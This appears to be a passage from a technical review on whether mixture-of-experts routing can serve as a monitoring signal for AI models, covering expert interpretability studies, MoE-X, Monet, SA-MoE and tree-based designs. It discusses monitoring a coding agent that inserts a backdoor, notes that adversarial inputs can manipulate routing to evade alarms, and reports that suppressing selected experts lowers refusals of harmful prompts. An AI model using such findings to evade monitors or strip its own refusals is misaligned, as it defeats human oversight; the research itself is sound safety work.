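The full set of router scores retains most of the signal. The weights of the chosen experts do about as well as counting words, and a list of which experts were chosen contains even less information. Pooling the choices from many tokens might recover some of the loss. Still, for this task, a developer who wanted a compact log would do much better to save all the router scores, which take up one thirty-second of the space of the hidden states.

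### Whether expert neurons are easier to read

Herbst and colleagues looked for readable parts of an MoE model both in the neurons inside each expert and in the expert as a whole. For the neurons, they used k-sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a concept using only k neurons. The method ranks neurons by how much their average value differs between tokens with and without the concept, keeps the top k, and fits a classifier to those. If one neuron works as well as 64, the concept has something close to a dedicated neuron.

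Herbst and colleagues ran this test on six dense and six MoE models, using 58 concepts such as verbs, LaTeX fractions, Python loops and words in capitals. The expert neurons scored higher than the dense models' neurons, and the gap was widest at k = 1. OLMoE beat the dense model OLMo-7B even though it uses only about a seventh as many parameters per token. Scores also rose as routing got sparser, from Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts, to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. They conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

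But their method gives MoE models many more chances to score well. For each concept, they trained probes on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, and reported the best score. At k = 1, they therefore chose the best of 32 neurons in OLMo-7B and the best of 1,024 in OLMoE. The best of 1,024 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 32, even if the neurons are equally good.

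The expert scores are also noisier. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens per concept and held out a quarter for testing, but they tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. An OLMoE expert that received an eighth of the test tokens was therefore tested on about 156, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that every layer and every expert has a true accuracy of 80%, that the router spreads tokens evenly, and that the errors are independent. The best score would then come out as follows through luck alone:

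| Model | Candidates | Test tokens for each | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 312 | 0.86 |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 156 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 0.95 |

Both reported patterns, the advantage of MoE models and the improvement with sparser routing, therefore appear even when all components are equally good. The real bias is probably smaller than in this case. If some experts truly are much better than others at detecting a concept, the winner will usually be one of the better ones, and luck will add less to its score. Choosing the winner on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would have removed the bias, but Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set.

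Filtering the tokens can also distort the F1 score. The 5,000 tokens are half positive and half negative, but an expert that handles LaTeX might receive nine positive tokens for every negative one. A probe that labels every token positive would then have an F1 of 0.95. Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the filtered sets.

I doubt that these effects explain the whole difference, since single expert neurons often scored near-perfectly, while the dense models had no good representation of some concepts. A toy model by Chaudhari and colleagues provides further evidence. Their networks had to compress lists of 100 independent features, most of them zero, into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the lists. One network was dense, and the others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and networks with more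 experts packed fewer. Features stored in different experts can't interfere with each other, so splitting the space limits the crosstalk.

The MoE networks reconstructed the features slightly less well, with losses about 0.03 to 0.08 higher, though the gap narrowed with more experts. The toy router also had an advantage over real ones because it received the 100 features before any compression, whereas a router in a language model receives a hidden state in which the features already overlap.

 

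These results concern the neurons inside experts, and the routing record doesn't include those neurons' activations. The record is readable only if each expert as a whole has a role that people can interpret.

### What it means when the router picks an expert

Herbst and colleagues think experts have meanings. For each expert in selected layers of three models, they found the text snippets in which it changed the hidden state the most, measured by the size of its output multiplied by its router weight. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from 20 of these snippets. A second language model then used the label to sort 10 snippets in which the expert was strongly active from 10 in which other experts were active. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8.

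Researchers have described the experts in mixture-of-experts models as specialists in narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, one continues legal and patent language, and one completes the jargon of role-playing games. In a follow-up test on 30 OLMoE experts, the researchers wrote new sentences to match each expert's labeled task. The expert was usually among the top eight in its layer at promoting the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't pick it at all in 80% of cases.

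Lasy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to express a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, had a language model describe each feature, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

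If an expert covered one topic, its 20 features would fall into one cluster. If the features were random, they would fall into about 50 × (1 − (49/50)^20) = 16.6 clusters. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, only about a third of the way from chance to a single topic. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to diodes and resistors, to the endings of brand names, and to punctuation in code and citations. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation, because unrelated topics share an expert much as unrelated features share a neuron.

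Some details of the method may raise the cluster count. Each feature could be assigned to only one expert, so a feature central to one expert's topic could go to another expert, leaving the first with a less related feature. Clustering can also put closely related features in neighbouring clusters. But a separate check without clustering also found little specialisation by topic. Across 16 sources of text, including scientific papers, code and legal documents, most gpt-oss-20b experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to that source's share of the total.

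Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why a router groups dissimilar topics under one expert. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, so training favors grouping them. Load balancing may also contribute, because when a batch covers only a few topics, spreading its tokens over all the experts splits up each topic. The second explanation seems weaker for OLMoE, whose training batches of four million tokens were large enough to include a great variety of text.

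### How both findings can be true

The two teams' label scores appear to conflict because they used different tests. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative snippets per expert and required a specific match with the context. Always answering yes scores 0.26 on their test and 0.67 on the balanced test that Herbst and colleagues used. On the stricter test, Herbst and colleagues' labelling method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. RouterInterp, which writes a longer description from up to 45 features, scored 0.49 and 0.60 on the same models.

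More importantly, Herbst and colleagues' labels describe experts at the moments when they contribute most, whereas a routing record includes every pick, even those where the expert adds almost nothing. The LaTeX expert, for example, receives nearly every kind of token but does something distinctive with them. Herbst and colleagues scored specialisation from 0, meaning the same mix of tokens as the layer as a whole, to 1, meaning no overlap with it. With the finest categories, the tokens that the LaTeX expert received scored 0.065, and the tokens that its output made more likely scored 0.349.

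An expert can therefore have a narrow function and still be a poor clue to the content of the text. It can also contain one neuron that responds only to diodes and another that responds only to bruises. The k-sparse probes would detect both, but the expert's selection alone doesn't reveal which one was relevant. Logging the size of each chosen expert's contribution might give a monitor more information, and would take only eight extra numbers per layer in the example above.

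The RouterInterp scores give a rough idea of how informative a pick is. On gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions had an average recall of 0.64 and precision of 0.47. For a typical expert with those figures, the description would fit about 64% of the snippets in which the router picked the expert and about 13% of those in which it didn't. A pick is therefore real evidence about the subject of the text, but weak evidence for raising an alarm, especially since the description may list four unrelated subjects.

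Studies of routing geometry also give little reason to expect tidy categories. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared the directions that experts use in six models and found that the separation between experts was about as large as the variation within one. The router's choices still outperformed the tested alternatives, so they were not arbitrary. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that, without an explicit training objective, we should not expect distances between router scores to match human ideas of similarity. Designs such as MoE-X and Monet change the experts to make them more readable.

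Even if nobody can say what any individual expert does, a classifier could still learn that choosing a certain combination of experts tends to accompany harmful runs, and raise an alarm when it appears. A single layer has over four billion possible combinations, so there is plenty of room for such patterns.

### Routing on harmful and harmless prompts

In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) looked for these patterns in Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, which has 256 experts across its 32 layers. Siddiky ran 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts and counted how often the router picked each expert. By Siddiky's thresholds, the router picked 216 experts about equally often for both groups, 22 more often for harmless prompts and 18 more often for harmful ones.

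With so few prompts, some of the 40 differences are probably due to chance or to the prompts' topics. Siddiky chose the thresholds by looking at the same data and didn't report how many experts would have passed them if the prompts had been shuffled between the groups.

Siddiky then suppressed the five experts that most favoured harmless prompts and ran 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. In a second experiment, Siddiky chose five experts by how strongly their router weights affected the model's prediction loss, and refusals fell from 34 to 22. But with nothing suppressed, the number of refusals differed by 10 between the two experiments, as much as the drop in the first.

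Comparing the same prompts before and after is more informative. In the first experiment, 18 responses changed from refusal to compliance and 8 changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The second experiment's split was 15 to 3, which would occur less than 1% of the time. So the experts chosen by their effect on the loss seem to matter for refusals, while the evidence is weaker for those chosen by counting picks, the method a routing record would allow. The study did not suppress five random experts as a control, so it can't show whether the choice of experts mattered. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts on three models and found that the experts singled out by routing counts do not reliably indicate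 where the refusal signal lies.

### The same harm in another language

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, controlled their prompts better by pairing 100 harmful prompts with harmless twins, which reduces the influence of subject matter. They translated the pairs into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam and tested them on Sarvam-30B, an Indian reasoning model whose MoE layers each have 128 experts and use six per token. For each layer and language, they listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether the prompt was harmful.

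They then compared the English list with each of the others, dividing the number of shared experts by the number on at least one of the two lists. The average was 0.43 at layer 11, or about six shared experts out of ten. By layer 18, the last, it had fallen to 0.027, below the 0.041 expected for two random lists. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same rise and fall.

A monitor that learned which late-layer experts signal harm in English would therefore track the wrong experts in Hindi, and tests in English would not reveal the problem. Expert selections in the middle layers should transfer better between languages. Hidden states look even more promising. At layer 11, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the corresponding directions in the other languages, where 1 would mean identical. A linear probe that works in one language at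 that layer may well work in the others.

### Detecting the topic or the decision

Like the misuse probes, a monitor that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones detects a property of the request, but does not necessarily predict how the model will respond.

In Sarvam-30B, the signals for harm and refusal are separate. Kompella and Mahajan compared runs in which the model refused with runs in which it complied, and found that the change in the hidden state that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most about 0.1. The harm signal was clearest in the middle layers, while the refusal change was largest in the last ones. When requests were in Indian languages, the model often complied even though its hidden states marked them as harmful.

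Much of the computation behind the refusals would also be missing from a routing record. Kompella and Mahajan traced the final push towards refusal partly to a shared expert, which processes every token, and found that the attention part of the last layer pushed against refusal. Recording the selection of a shared expert adds no information because it is always selected, and attention doesn't involve choosing experts. Both can affect the record only indirectly, by changing the hidden states that later routers receive, and after the last layer there are no more routers until the next token.

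This matters most when the model itself is the threat. If a coding agent inserts a backdoor while fixing an ordinary bug, the prompt and most of the text the agent reads are harmless. To find out whether routing can reveal such a decision, experimenters would need to run the same prompt many times, separate the runs in which the agent misbehaved from the others, and check whether the router's choices before the harmful action predicted which runs would go wrong. Neither Siddiky nor Kompella and Mahajan report a detection rate or a false positive rate for any alarm based on routing.

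Work on hallucinations comes closer, because it concerns text that the model itself produces. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, trained a small classifier to flag false statements as a model writes them. One of its inputs is the entropy of the router's weights,

H = −(sum of g(i) × log g(i) over all experts i)

which is high when the router spreads its weight over many experts and low when it strongly favours one. The idea is that an undecided router may indicate an unfamiliar subject. Other inputs track which experts the model has used so far in the answer and how much the chosen experts' outputs disagree.

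Across five datasets and two MoE models, the classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for single tokens, with no extra forward passes. But it also uses summaries of the hidden states and attention, which dense models have too, so these figures don't show how well routing data would work alone. Several of the MoE inputs also require the router's full set of weights or the experts' outputs, which a compact log of the chosen experts would not include.

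Adversarial inputs can also manipulate routing, so any alarm built on it would need testing against people who are trying to evade it.

Routing is part of the model's computation, so it might be more dependable than an ordinary probe. Du and colleagues tested this for their own signal, the correctness of a reasoning step. While a model judged a step, they left the text unchanged but replaced the router scores in every MoE layer with scores recorded on a step from another problem, once using a correct step and once a faulty one. If the model used routing to carry information about correctness, the scores from the faulty step should have pushed its verdict further towards "incorrect".

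Replacing the router scores shifted the verdicts in all nine models tested, by more than random changes of the same size. But whether the new scores came from a correct or a faulty step made a detectable difference in only one model, gpt-oss-20b. When the hidden state after a single MoE layer was replaced instead, its source made a detectable difference in eight of the nine. A probe could read correctness from the router scores, and the scores influenced the verdict, but the information about correctness mostly didn't reach the verdict through the choice of experts. A monitor that reads correctness from the router therefore relies on a correlation, much like a probe on the hidden states, and has less information to work with.

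## Mixture-of-experts models redesigned to be readable

Experts in ordinary MoE models often mix unrelated subjects, as the RouterInterp results showed. Three research teams have changed the MoE layer to make it easier to read or trace. MoE-X keeps a few large experts and is designed to give each neuron inside them a single meaning. Monet divides the layer into hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, each intended to cover one subject. SA-MoE leaves the experts unchanged and logs how each routing decision was made.

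### Why a wide, sparse layer should be easier to read

Width and sparsity should both reduce superposition. With more neurons, fewer features have to share a neuron, and if only a few neurons are active on each token, the features that do share interfere less often. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on chess in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. In chess, researchers can check whether a neuron's activity matches the position on the board.

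They trained small models to predict the next character in written records of games. With 12 types of piece and 64 squares, a position consists of 768 yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a white knight on f3. They used two scores:

- Coverage takes, for each fact, the single neuron and threshold that detect it best, and averages the F1 scores over all facts.
- Reconstruction keeps only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a fact in the training games. It then rebuilds the board in new games from those neurons alone and computes the F1 score of the result.

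Widening a dense model's feed-forward layers raised its coverage to 0.53. A narrower model with a sparse autoencoder attached, at a similar total size, scored 0.45. Coverage somewhat favours wide layers because they offer more neurons to choose from. Reconstruction is harder to raise by chance because it tests the chosen neurons on new games.

A wide dense layer has to run every neuron on every token. An MoE layer gets the same width with less computation. It is mathematically the same as one wide feed-forward layer containing all the experts' neurons, with each neuron multiplied by its expert's router weight. The MoE chess models have 8 experts of 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 in total. Only two experts run per token, so 12,288 of these neurons are zero for any given token.

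### How MoE-X makes its experts sparse

That leaves 4,096 neurons in the two active experts. With GELU, a common nonlinear function, about 4,091 of them are nonzero on an average token. MoE-X instead uses ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and cuts the average to about 313. A new router then cuts it to about 166.

An ordinary router has its own weights. The MoE-X router calculates its scores from the experts' weights, and favours experts that will have few active neurons. For each expert, it works as follows:

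1. For each number x(i) in the hidden state, take the mean μ(i) and variance v(i) of the weights connecting it to the expert's neurons.
2. Compute m = sum of μ(i) × x(i), and s² = sum of v(i) × x(i)². If the weights were normally distributed, the neurons' inputs would have mean m and standard deviation s.
3. Estimate the number of active neurons as D × Φ(m/s), where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

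The layer runs the two experts with the lowest estimates. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, m/s = −1 gives an estimate of 325 active neurons, and m/s = −1.5 gives 137. In tests, the correlation between the router's scores and the true counts was stronger than −0.95.

Each choice made by MoE-X's router has an exact definition, unlike an ordinary router's choices, but that definition concerns the number of active neurons rather than the subject of the text. A monitor would therefore need to log the active neurons themselves, about 166 per layer, and the routing record alone might be of very little use.

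### Readability scores in chess and language

All the chess models predicted moves about equally well. Their readability differed much more:

| Chess model in Yang and colleagues' tests | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary MoE with the new router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
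| Ordinary MoE with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |

An ordinary MoE already achieves nearly all of the improvement in coverage, which fits the single-neuron results of Herbst and colleagues. MoE-X's reconstruction score is 0.106 higher than the ordinary MoE's, and ReLU alone accounts for 0.095 of that. The router's contribution is small enough that it could be noise. But in the dense model, ReLU lowered reconstruction from 0.608 to 0.581.

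The high score also depends on upcycling, in which developers copy the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model into every expert and then continue training. Without it, MoE-X reconstructs the board slightly less well than a dense model trained for longer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to undertraining, because each expert sees only a quarter of the tokens when two of eight run. They describe upcycling for MoE-X but not for Monet, so some of the large gap between the two may come from training.

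Even a neuron that meets the 95% standard could be a poor alarm for rare events. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so at most about 4% of the 768 facts are true at once. Suppose a neuron detects half the cases of a fact that holds 4% of the time, and 95% of its signals are correct. Its false positive rate is then about 0.11%. If 1 run in 100,000 is harmful, as in the earlier examples, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 220 false alarms for each harmful run it caught.

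Yang and colleagues also trained language models on web text and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. On one test set, the larger MoE-X model scored 14.8, compared with 15.4 for an ordinary MoE and 17.2 for a dense model with fewer active parameters. At the smaller size, the ordinary MoE did better, scoring 18.4 to MoE-X's 19.4. The redesign therefore seems to sacrifice little performance at these sizes, though nobody has measured how much extra training compute it would need to match an ordinary model.

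The readability test used a language model to describe each of 1,000 random neurons, then used a language model to predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. The smaller MoE-X roughly matched a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, and the larger one did better. The published examples include neurons for times of day, currency symbols, hyphenated words and abbreviations with dots. These are easy to name, but most are surface features of the text that a monitor could detect without looking inside the model.

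### How Monet builds 262,144 experts per layer

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONET* that ordinary MoE models have too few experts, so their experts mix subjects. Storing far more experts separately would take too much memory. In PEER, an earlier design with tiny experts, a million experts need 4.3 billion parameters per layer when hidden states have 2,048 numbers.

Monet instead assembles its experts from halves. Each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can join any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. In the simpler version, expert (i, j) computes

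E(x) = V(j) × σ(U(i) × x + b(i)) + c(j)

where U(i) and b(i) belong to first half i, V(j) and c(j) belong to second half j, and σ is a nonlinear function. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 neurons. The halves contain about 34 million weights per layer, whereas separate experts would need about 17 billion. Another version splits each expert side by side, and the benchmark scores below come from that version.

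For each token, the router scores the two sets of halves separately, keeps the highest-scoring halves in each set and gives them weights. An expert's weight is the product of its halves' weights, so halves with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 make an expert with a weight of 0.3. The layer does this eight times in parallel and adds up the results. To save memory and compute, four consecutive layers share these choices.

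This arrangement restricts which experts can be active together. If one of the parallel routers selects first halves 3 and 7 and second halves 4 and 9, it activates experts (3, 4), (3, 9), (7, 4) and (7, 9). It can't activate only (3, 4) and (7, 9). Yang and colleagues suspect that this restriction explains Monet's low chess scores.

Monet also loses the usual MoE compute saving, because it computes every expert half on every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero. The 1.4-billion-parameter model uses about 8% more compute than a comparable dense model, and would use 29% more if every layer did its own routing. Its router weights total 8 × 1,024 × 6 = 49,152 numbers per token, as many as its hidden states. Most of these weights are zero, so a log that skipped the zeros would be smaller.

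On eight standard benchmarks, the largest Monet model, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. Both models trained on only 100 billion tokens. OLMoE improved from 50.2% to 57.1% between 100 billion and 5 trillion tokens, so it's hard to know how Monet and the dense model would compare after full training.

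### What Monet's experts respond to

Some of Monet's experts look narrowly specialized. One responds to chemical formulas and another to the names of US states. The token "Bay" activates one expert in "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian", so these experts evidently respond to context as well as spelling.

Other experts respond to words with less in common. One that Park and colleagues list under biology responds to "species" and "extinction", but also to the "tort" in "tortoiseshell", "tortilla" and "tortured souls". Another responds to "idiot" and sometimes to "idolatrous". Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only examples and have not measured how often a description fits.

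Their stronger evidence comes from switching experts off. They assigned an expert to a subject if its average routing weight there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. They then removed the experts for each of 14 subjects in turn and retested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. OLMoE had no experts that met this standard, so they removed the most active ones, and in the dense model they removed neurons. Averaging their results over the 14 subjects gives:

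| Model tested by Park and colleagues | Points lost in the targeted subject | Points lost in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dense model, 1.3 billion parameters | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Removal is much more selective in Monet, though the comparison is inexact because the selection rules differ. But removing Monet's biology experts only lowered its biology score from 40.5% to 35.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. A monitor that watched only those experts could miss much of the model's use of biological knowledge.

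The effects are larger for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and removed its Python experts, about 3.6% of the total. The share of Python tasks it could solve within 100 attempts fell from 31.6% to 1.1%, while the average for five other languages fell by only 1.1 points. When given one Python function to complete, the altered model wrote C-style code. Removing the JavaScript experts, which were three times as numerous, reduced the share of JavaScript tasks solved only from 30.4% to 21.3%.

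Park and colleagues came closest to monitoring in a test on toxic language. For each expert, they computed the correlation between its routing weight and a toxicity score. The strongest correlations among their published examples are about 0.35, so the routing weight of such an expert explains only about an eighth of the variation in toxicity. Combining many experts might work much better, but they used the correlations to choose which experts to remove and did not build a detector. Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 93% to 77%, with no change in the average benchmark score.

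### How SA-MoE records a routing decision

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, approach the problem differently. In an ordinary MoE model, the router reads the same hidden state as everything else, so an auditor can't easily tell which earlier layers led it to prefer one expert. SA-MoE adds a separate list of 128 numbers, the routing state, which only the routers read. For each token:

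1. The routing state s starts at zero.
2. At each layer, the router computes its scores from the hidden state x and the routing state: z = A × x + B × s. The two experts with the highest scores run, but they receive only x.
3. After the experts have run, a small network proposes a change u to the routing state, with each number between −1 and 1.
4. The layer adds u to s, limits each number to the range from −5 to 5, and logs the actual change, d.

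Javat and Kazakov call each change a write. Since s starts at zero, it always equals the sum of the writes so far. This lets an auditor split up its influence on any later choice. If B(a) and B(b) are the rows of B for experts a and b, the routing state favours a over b by

(B(a) − B(b)) · s = sum of (B(a) − B(b)) · d over all earlier layers

Suppose the routing state favours expert 5 over expert 9 by 0.8 at layer 15. The log might show +0.9 from layer 3, −0.4 from layer 9 and +0.3 from layer 12. Javat and Kazakov call this breakdown the routing ledger. It is exact for the routing state's part of the score, but it leaves out the part that comes directly from the hidden state.

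The routing state persists from layer to layer within one forward pass but resets to zero for the next token. If an instruction ten pages earlier affects a routing choice, attention has to carry that influence through the hidden states. The ledger might show the layer where the influence entered the routing state, but it can't show that the influence came from the instruction.

Javat and Kazakov tested the design on upcycled versions of two small models, SmolLM2 and Gemma, with about 1.4 billion parameters each, and trained every variant three times. The routing state added 0.6% to the computation per token on SmolLM2 and 0.3% on Gemma, and prediction quality barely changed. For single inputs, SA-MoE ran about 20% slower on SmolLM2 and 13% faster on Gemma, a difference probably due more to the software than to the design. Logging every write takes 7.7 kilobytes per token on SmolLM2, less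 than a quarter of the space needed to log its hidden states.

The routers rely heavily on the new state. When Javat and Kazakov removed its contribution from one router at a time, the chosen pair of experts changed in 87.6% of cases on SmolLM2 and 69.9% on Gemma.

### What provenance is worth without meaning

Javat and Kazakov do not claim that any expert, or any number in the routing state, stands for something a person could name. Their training doesn't tie these parts to concepts, and the ledger's arithmetic would be equally exact if every expert mixed a dozen subjects. An auditor could learn that layer 3 pushed a token towards expert 5 without knowing what either does. Javat and Kazakov also do not claim that the design improves safety.

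Such a record could help investigators once something else has raised an alarm, but a monitor can't use it to determine whether a run is harmful. If investigators already knew that a certain expert helped produce a bad action, they could use the record to find which layers had steered the token towards that expert, and examine those layers first. A classifier might also learn to recognise unusual patterns of writes, but nobody has tested this.

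Even in an investigation, an auditor will rarely find a single origin in the ledger. More than 90% of the total contribution, ignoring signs, comes from writes before the most recent one, and it is spread over the equivalent of about nine equal writes on SmolLM2 and six on Gemma. The largest contribution is also not always the most important cause. Javat and Kazakov undid each write in turn, reran the rest of the model and measured how much the routing choice changed. In one trained copy of each model, the ledger's largest entry was the most influential write in 25% of cases on SmolLM2 and 80% on Gemma. A method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the choice is to each write, identified the most influential write in 77% of cases on SmolLM2 and 84% on Gemma.

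Similar tracing is possible without the new architecture. Javat and Kazakov applied an existing attribution method to ordinary MoE models, and its ranking of earlier components agreed moderately well with the effects of removing them. With enough training examples, the ordinary hidden states also predicted future routing slightly better than the routing state did. SA-MoE is more convenient because its record is compact and ready to use as soon as the forward pass ends.

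### Comparing cost, reliability and causal role

The three designs have different baselines and purposes, so readers can compare what each team measured but can't rank the scores on one scale.

| | MoE-X | Monet | SA-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 555 million active parameters | 4.1 billion parameters | 1.4 billion parameters, about 411 million active |
| Added computation | Small extra router cost | About 8% over a dense model | Under 1% over an ordinary MoE |
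| Main evidence of reliability | Board reconstruction of 0.840 | Selected examples | Exact sums, but only for the routing state |
| Strongest causal test | None on individual neurons | Removing Python experts nearly eliminates Python ability | Removing the state changes 70–88% of expert choices |
| Error rates for detecting harmful runs | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

All three are built-in methods under Gao and colleagues' definition, because their readable or traceable parts help compute the output. Monet has the best evidence that these parts affect something people can name. But that evidence is for groups of thousands of experts, and an alarm based on only a few might be much less reliable.

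A fair test would be to train a classifier on MoE-X's neurons or Monet's routing weights, train an ordinary probe on the hidden states of a comparable dense model, and compare their errors on unfamiliar harmful and harmless runs. Probes already use very little compute, so the classifier on the redesigned model would have to make fewer errors. The redesign would also need to work at a larger scale. *Interpretable by Construction*, a 2026 forum post about a design that builds on PEER and Monet, covers only models with fewer than a billion parameters and leaves open whether the approach will scale until there are results at 8 billion or more.

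A comment on that post raises a problem for any monitor that reads neurons or experts one at a time. Training could give combinations their own meanings. For example, one expert alone might stand for "dog", another alone for "cat", and both together for "bird". A monitor watching for dogs would then raise false alarms about birds, even if the first expert's description was accurate whenever it was active alone. The developer proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than expected by chance. But this check would also flag experts for "Python" and "software" simply because those subjects occur together, so the test would also have to establish what the model does differently when both experts are active.

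## Decision trees combined with neural networks

A decision tree reaches its output through a short series of tests, and the result of each test determines which one comes next. The tests are at the tree's nodes, and the outputs are at its leaves, where the branches end. Suppose a small tree decides whether a coding agent may run a command. It first tests whether the command deletes files, then whether any of those files are outside the project folder, and finally whether the user asked for the deletion. If the answers are yes, yes and no, the tree reaches a leaf that blocks the command.

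A full tree of this depth has seven tests and eight leaves, but each command goes through only three tests. The record "yes, yes, no" takes three bits and is a complete account of the decision, because every command with those answers ends at the same leaf, whatever else is true of it. The tree also shows that the outcome would have changed if the user had asked for the deletion, since the last answer would then have led to a different leaf.

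A large language model that worked this way would be very easy to monitor. Nobody knows how to build one, but researchers have combined decision trees with neural networks in several ways, and each combination keeps some of this property.

### Training with yes-or-no choices

*Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build a tree. The algorithm tries every available test and keeps the one that best separates the labelled examples. A common measure is Gini impurity, which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples in one class. If half of 100 commands are harmful, the impurity is 0.5. A test that splits them into two groups of 50, one with 45 harmful commands and the other with 5, lowers the impurity to 0.18. The algorithm then repeats the search within each group.

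This works if someone supplies a list of possible tests. Neural networks instead learn their own features by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient descent can't find that direction for a hard yes-or-no test, because a tiny change in the test's weights almost never changes its answer.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, got around this by making the choices soft. Each node computes the probability of taking the right-hand branch,

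p = σ(β(w·x + b))

where x is the input, w, b and σ work as in a linear probe, and a larger β makes the choice more decisive. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. During training every leaf counts in proportion to the chance of reaching it, so every node gets a gradient. A penalty pushes nodes to use both branches, much as load balancing does for experts. In use, the tree's output comes from the single most probable leaf.

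A decision tree of depth 8 correctly classified 94.45% of images of handwritten digits. Training it partly on a neural network's predictions raised its accuracy to 96.76%, but the network itself reached 99.21%, so the improved tree still made about four times as many mistakes. Frosst and Hinton attribute the gap to the lower nodes, which are trained on only a small fraction of the data. The tree's advantage is that people can inspect the test at each node by viewing its weights as an image. For example, one node distinguishes a 3 from an 8 by whether there is ink where the open ends of the 3 would close.

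### A tree in place of the last layer

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) keeps nearly the whole neural network and replaces only the last layer with a decision tree. In an ordinary image classifier, that layer has a weight vector for each class, and the network predicts the class whose vector best matches the hidden state. NBDT groups similar vectors into a tree and gives each inner node the average of the vectors below it. Each inner node tests which of its two children's vectors better matches the hidden state. The choice is soft, meaning that each child gets a probability, and an additional training penalty encourages high probabilities along the path to the correct class.

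Combining a neural network with a decision tree in this way loses little accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the tree version of one network scored 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the original. On a smaller benchmark with 100 classes, another tree version scored 77.09%, compared with 75.92% for its original network and 64.45% for a conventional hard tree built on neural features.

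But the soft choices that preserve accuracy also make the path an incomplete record, because the answer can depend on nodes that are not on it. Suppose the top node gives the left branch a probability of 0.55 and the right branch 0.45. If the next node on the left splits evenly between its two leaves, each ends up with about 0.28. If the next node on the right gives one of its leaves 0.95, that leaf ends up with about 0.43 and becomes the answer, even though the top node gave the left branch the higher probability. Wan and colleagues designed the model this way so that it could recover from early mistakes.

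The tree also covers only the network's last step. In a language model, that step picks the next token, so a similar tree might show a model narrowing its choice from verbs to "delete". The computation that determines whether the deletion is sabotage would happen in the earlier layers, which would be as hard to read as before.

### Trees inside a language model's layers

Belcak and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Fast Feedforward Networks*, put a decision tree inside the network to save compute. Their layer replaces the feed-forward part of a transformer layer with a tree whose leaves are small blocks of neurons. During training, the layer mixes the outputs of all leaves, and an optional penalty pushes nodes towards firm choices. At inference, each node rounds its choice to yes or no, so only one leaf runs. An MoE router makes a similar choice in one step, like a tree with a single level and many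 branches.

As the choices harden, each leaf learns from fewer examples. In a tree with 2,048 leaves, a training batch of 16,384 tokens gives each leaf an average of eight. Belcak and Wattenhofer call this the shrinking batch problem and warn that it can make training stall or behave erratically.

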